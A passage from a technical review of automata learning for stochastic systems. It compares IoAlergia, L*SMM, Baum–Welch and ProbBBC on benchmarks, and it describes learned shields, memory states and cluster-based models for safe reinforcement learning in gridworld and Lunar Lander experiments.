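The slot machine results are another reason for caution. Muškardin and colleagues cite Mao and colleagues as a source for this benchmark, yet IoAlergia had a mean error of 0.35 after more than 1.5 million traces, while Mao and colleagues got good results from tens of thousands. Differences in machine version, trace length or the choice of ε could all contribute.

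Uniformly random traces also differ from real logs. Ordinary users of a protocol send sensible sequences, which reach deep states more often than random inputs do but rarely contain mistakes. Passive learning from logs could therefore do better or worse than in this table, depending on what an engineer wants to know.

### Learning with far fewer traces

Giovanni Bacci and colleagues instead used the Baum–Welch algorithm in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021). The algorithm dates from the 1960s and 1970s and fits models whose states are not directly visible. It starts with a fixed number of states and a guess at the probabilities. For every trace, it computes how likely the system was to be in each state at each step, then uses these likelihoods as fractional counts to update the probabilities. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.

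Every trace improves the estimates without first having to pass a test of which state it belongs to. But the user has to choose the number of states, and the result can depend on the initial guess.

According to Muškardin and colleagues, the passive form of this method learns more accurate models than IoAlergia but takes more computing time. The active form uses its current model to choose its next inputs. It needs fewer traces than L*SMM but learns less accurate models, so it can save traces when a rough model is enough. Muškardin and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, in the hope of high accuracy from even fewer samples.

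### Newer work on sampling cost

Some of IoAlergia's errors come from its rule for merging states, and researchers have since improved it. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) tested several versions on a simulated car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time when the car is locked. They used only 200 random traces, each 10 to 20 steps long. Standard IoAlergia merged too many states, and its state count was off by one.

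A better version scores each possible merge by how many comparisons support it, and carries out the best-supported merge instead of the first acceptable one. It also checks each original node against the state that the merge would create. Its only mistake was to merge the faulty armed state with the working one, which makes the model less useful to an engineer trying to reproduce the fault. With enough data, all the versions learn the correct model.

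*AALpy*, an open-source Python library for automata learning from DES-Lab in Graz, now includes a scored version of IoAlergia alongside the standard one and L*SMM. Comparing them on the six benchmarks would show whether the gap between active and passive learning has narrowed. Von Berg and Aichernig plan to combine the two approaches, for example by using expert knowledge to generate traces of safety-critical behaviour.

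Active learning also wastes samples. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, point out that learners for probabilistic systems reset the system often, so they visit the states near the start far more than the rest. The coffee machine's table shows the same imbalance on a small scale.

Dengler and colleagues study systems with deterministic outputs but random response times. To estimate the delays, they require at least 1,000 visits to each transition. A simple extension of L* repeats each experiment 1,000 times, passing through the first few transitions again and again. Their method first learns the state diagram with ordinary L*, then plans a route that gives every transition the visits it still needs with as few extra steps as possible. This is a version of the postman problem, in which a postman must cover certain streets, except that the route can also use resets to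 return to the start.

The planned route needed far fewer steps than the simple extension on every benchmark tested. L*SMM can't use this approach directly, because with random outputs the system may leave the planned route at any step. A learner would have to choose each input based on the state the system had reached, and it would need a reasonably accurate model before it could plan.

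## How are such models used in verification and safe reinforcement learning?

Once an engineer has converted a learned SMM to an MDP, Prism can compute the highest probability that a property such as "the system crashes within eight inputs" holds. It also returns a strategy, a rule for choosing each input, that achieves this probability. For debugging, the strategy can be more useful than the probability because it shows how to provoke the crash.

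A strategy picks inputs according to the current state. The engineer can't observe the state of a black box, but can track it by following the inputs and outputs through the learned model.

If the model lacks a state, the probability and the strategy computed from it may both be wrong. A real black box comes with no true model for comparison, so an engineer has to test the result on the system itself.

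### Testing the result on the system

Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, automated this test. Their method, ProbBBC, extends an older technique for deterministic systems and works in a loop:

1. The original L*MDP learns an MDP from the system.
2. Prism computes the best strategy for the property and its probability on this MDP.
3. ProbBBC runs the strategy on the system 5,000 times. A t-test compares the share of successful runs with Prism's figure.
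4. If they differ, ProbBBC looks for the shortest recorded trace whose last output is clearly more or less frequent than the MDP predicts. The learner gets this trace as a counterexample, and the loop starts again.
5. If ProbBBC finds no such trace, it tries random inputs. It stops when these reveal no difference either.

After 5,000 runs, the measured success rate is within 0.02 of the strategy's true success rate with 95% confidence. If a strategy crashes the system in 40% of these runs, the engineer knows that the highest crash probability any strategy can achieve is at least about 40%, even if the model is wrong. The claim that no other strategy crashes it more often still depends on the model.

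Shijubo and colleagues compared ProbBBC with a method that Aichernig and Tappler published in 2019. That method also alternates between learning and model checking, but it learns passively with IoAlergia. It collects new traces by mostly following the best strategy found so far and occasionally choosing a random input. It handles only reachability properties, such as reaching a goal or a crash.

The table gives the success rate of the strategies each method found, averaged over 20 repetitions. The fourth column shows ProbBBC without the strategy runs, using only random tests.

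| System and property | True maximum | ProbBBC | ProbBBC, random tests only | Aichernig and Tappler's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-state gridworld, goal within 10 steps | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.569 |
| 72-state gridworld, goal within 13 steps | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Consensus protocol, finished within 20 steps | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.113 | 0.218 |
| MQTT, crash within 17 steps | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
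| TCP, crash within 17 steps | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.771 |

ProbBBC's average was above 97.5% of the true maximum for all 24 properties in the study. The earlier method fell short of that level for 12 of them, according to the article's table (its text gives 11). On the larger gridworld, some of the earlier method's runs never found a strategy that reached the goal. Shijubo and colleagues think the method often gets stuck because it keeps sampling around a mediocre strategy. It tends to improve faster than ProbBBC at the start.

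ProbBBC's lead comes partly from its strategy runs, which concentrate the experiments on the part of the system that affects the property. With random tests only, the same active learner did far worse on TCP than the passive method did.

Random inputs may have caused a good part of IoAlergia's large error on TCP in the benchmarks for L*SMM, where it learned only from random traces. Here it learned from traces that a strategy had helped to choose, and the resulting strategies for TCP were nearly perfect. The two studies measure different things, though, since a strategy can work well even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

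Learning a strategy can take many inputs and a long time. The comparison allowed each method between 1.2 million and 15 million inputs, depending on the system. At one input per second, that would take from two weeks to almost six months. On random gridworlds with 196 states, ProbBBC needed about 3.5 hours on average to find a near-optimal strategy. According to the fitted curve, doubling the number of states makes this about ten times longer. L*SMM might reduce the number of inputs, but Shijubo and colleagues did not test it.

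### Learning a shield during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward. After each step, it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

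where r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over all actions a′, η sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

An agent of this kind learns that a pit is dangerous by falling into it. If the reward for a fall is −100 and η is 0.1, one fall lowers the value of that move from 0 to −10. The values for other squares next to pits stay the same, so the agent may have to fall from each of them too.

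A shield can prevent such falls, but it needs a model of the environment. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues learned this model from the agent's own experience. At first the shield allows every action. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, and IoAlergia learns an MDP from the recorded traces. The program Tempest then computes a shield from the MDP, and the agent continues training with the new shield. The experiments repeated this cycle 30 times, each time using all the traces collected so far.

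The MDP only has to describe what matters for safety. In the experiments, an agent moves through a gridworld with pits and slippery squares. Q-learning uses the agent's exact coordinates, but IoAlergia gets only the type of terrain and which of the four neighbouring squares are pits. Squares that look alike and behave alike can share a state in the MDP, so data from a fall at one square also helps the agent avoid falls at the others.

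For each state and action in the MDP, Tempest computes val(s, a), the probability of avoiding pits for the next two steps if the agent takes action a now and the safest action afterwards. The shield blocks a if

val(s, a) < 0.95 · max val(s, a′).

Suppose moving right has a 10% risk of slipping into a pit, and the safest action on the next square has a 5% risk. The value of moving right, which is the probability of staying safe for both steps, is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If moving up is completely safe for two steps, its value is 1 and the limit is 0.95, so the shield blocks moving right. If every other action were riskier, the shield would allow moving right, because the rule never blocks the safest action.

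The rule allows small risks to add up. It permits an action with a 4% risk even where a completely safe one exists, and an agent that takes 20 such actions in a row has a 56% chance of falling into a pit. The shield also misses any danger that doesn't appear within two steps of planning.

If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the MDP has no data on it. During training, the method assumes that such an action changes nothing, so the shield lets the agent explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that an untried action is unsafe.

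They tested the method on 24 gridworlds, with three layouts in eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times:

| Layout | Three smallest sizes | Larger sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag, with pits close to the direct route | Hardly any difference | Shielded agents learned faster and fell less often |
| Walls, with pits and walls blocking the shortest paths | Hardly any difference | Shielded agents learned faster and fell less often |
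| Slippery shortcuts, with pits farther from the best route | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |

In the fourth-smallest zigzag world, shielded agents had a positive average score after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for unshielded ones. In the largest wall world, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still couldn't after 30,000.

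The size of the learned MDP helps explain the difference between small and large worlds. In the three smallest wall worlds, the MDP had slightly more states than the world had squares, so it was no simpler than the agent's own table. In the larger wall worlds, it had fewer states than squares, and the benefit grew with this difference. Results in the zigzag worlds were less reliable. In the largest one, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned MDPs lacked information relevant to safety.

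The agent must also commit some safety violations before the shield can prevent others. In the fourth zigzag world, agents with and without a shield kept falling into pits early on, and the shielded ones began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 episodes. Such falls are acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot that a single fall would destroy.

### Shields that allow for uncertainty

A shield based on a few observations can block safe actions or allow unsafe ones. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, account for this by estimating an interval for each probability. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the user accepts at most 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield can hinder training, because it stops the agent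 from collecting the data that would show a blocked action to be safe.

This method assumes that the user knows all the states and possible transitions, so it only has to learn the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a setting where the transition graph is unknown and the user instead supplies a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. This minimum allows transitions that never appear in the data to be ruled out. If it is 5%, for example, the chance that 100 attempts would all miss a possible transition is 0.6%. The learned model comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which the models from IoAlergia and L*SMM lack.

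### Learned states as a memory

Q-learning can fail when the agent can't observe its full state. In a test environment called OfficeWorld, the agent sees only which of four rooms it is in, although each room has nine squares. The right move depends on the square, so a table with one row per room can't represent a good strategy, and the agent needs some memory of the path it took.

*Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned MDP as the agent's memory. IoAlergia regularly learns a new MDP from all the episodes so far. The agent tracks its state in the MDP as it acts, and the Q-table has a separate row for each combination of observation and learned state. Each new MDP has different states, so the algorithm empties the Q-table and refills it by replaying the recorded episodes. At a chosen point,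 it stops updating the MDP and continues with Q-learning alone.

In OfficeWorld, when the agent used only the room number, the values of the four moves in Room 1 were all between −0.35 and −0.45, so it had little reason to prefer any of them. With learned states, the best move became clear. It was left in one state, with a value of 0.75, and up in another, with a value of 0.40.

The experiments compared this method with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. To give these agents a memory, Muškardin and colleagues either supplied the last five observations or used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In his doctoral thesis, Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, added agents that also remember their last few actions. The table includes both sets of comparisons:

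| Environment | Difficulty | Fewest steps possible | Q-learning with learned states | Best deep learning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld | Only the room is visible | 12 | 12 steps, after 3,000 episodes | 12 steps, after 1,000 episodes |
| ConfusingOfficeWorld | Diagonally opposite rooms look the same | 12 | 18 steps, after 16,000 episodes | 12 steps, after 3,000 episodes |
| GravityDomain | Gravity often pulls the agent down until it reaches a switch | 18 | 18 steps, after 2,000 to 3,000 episodes | 75 steps, after 30,000 episodes |
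| ThinMaze | The agent sees only walls and the goal | 20 | 32 steps, after 27,000 episodes | Not solved |

These figures come from the best training run of each method, so they don't show how reliably each one succeeds. The deep learning result for ConfusingOfficeWorld comes from an agent in the thesis that remembers its actions. None of the deep learning agents in the 2022 paper solved that environment, so part of the original advantage of using learned states came from comparison with weaker agents. The method with learned states kept a clear lead in GravityDomain and ThinMaze. In GravityDomain, its agent went to the switch first, while most of the deep learning agents just kept moving up and reached the goal in about half of the tests.

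The method also trained faster than the deep learning agents in OfficeWorld, taking about three seconds compared with 48 to 373 seconds.

With unlimited data, the method finds the best strategy if a finite deterministic MDP can describe everything the agent observes. The coffee machine with the hidden jam doesn't meet this condition. IoAlergia would learn separate states for the first few coins and then treat all longer sequences alike. Such an approximation can still be good enough for choosing actions.

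### Continuous environments and tests of trained agents

The methods above need a limited set of possible observations. If an agent observes exact positions and speeds, it may never see the same state twice, and IoAlergia has nothing to merge. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues therefore grouped similar states into 128 to 512 clusters and used the cluster numbers as observations (*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, 2023).

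They began with 2,500 episodes from an agent that had already learned the task. IoAlergia learned a first MDP from these, and the method then improved it as Aichernig and Tappler's 2019 method does. The final MDPs had between 213 and 1,122 states, whereas without clusters they would have had hundreds of thousands.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the resulting strategy landed successfully 81% of the time and scored higher than two of three deep learning agents. This version relied on features of the spacecraft's state chosen by hand. With automatically chosen features, the success rate was 35%. The method is also limited because it needs a trained agent at the start, although this matters less if the purpose is to examine that agent.

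The later conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the learned model for differential testing, which compares how two agents perform on the same task. The model is used to choose tests that cover a wide range of situations. These tests revealed significant differences in how often the agents failed.

### Why these studies learn passively

The studies of shielding, partial observability and continuous environments all use IoAlergia, so their results are not evidence for L*SMM. The most likely reason for using IoAlergia is that an agent in training produces thousands of traces anyway, and IoAlergia can learn from them without further experiments. L*SMM would have to choose the actions itself at least part of the time. It would also try actions that the agent had neglected, including dangerous ones, which would defeat the purpose of a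 shield outside a simulator.

Abstraction can also give the same observation for two squares that lead to different places, if their terrain and neighbouring pits match. If the agent slips and could land on either, the observation doesn't show which one it reached, so the environment no longer meets the condition that state, input and output determine the next state. This is one reason some of the learned MDPs in the shielding experiments had more states than the gridworld had squares.

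IoAlergia still terminates in such cases because it learns from a fixed set of traces. According to Muškardin, L*SMM usually stops at a finite approximation too. Only a learner with exact probabilities would keep adding states forever. Hidden states therefore make L*SMM less accurate but still usable, and the availability of traces without extra sampling seems the stronger reason to learn passively.

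Tappler and colleagues name active learning as future work and cite the original L*MDP and the 2021 algorithm as candidates. No published study appears to have combined either with a shield. The closest work they cite, by Waga and colleagues, uses automata learning to build shields during training but assumes a deterministic environment. In a simulator, L*SMM could explore the dangerous actions before the agent starts training. Comparing it with IoAlergia at an equal number of steps would show whether its shield prevents more of the early falls.
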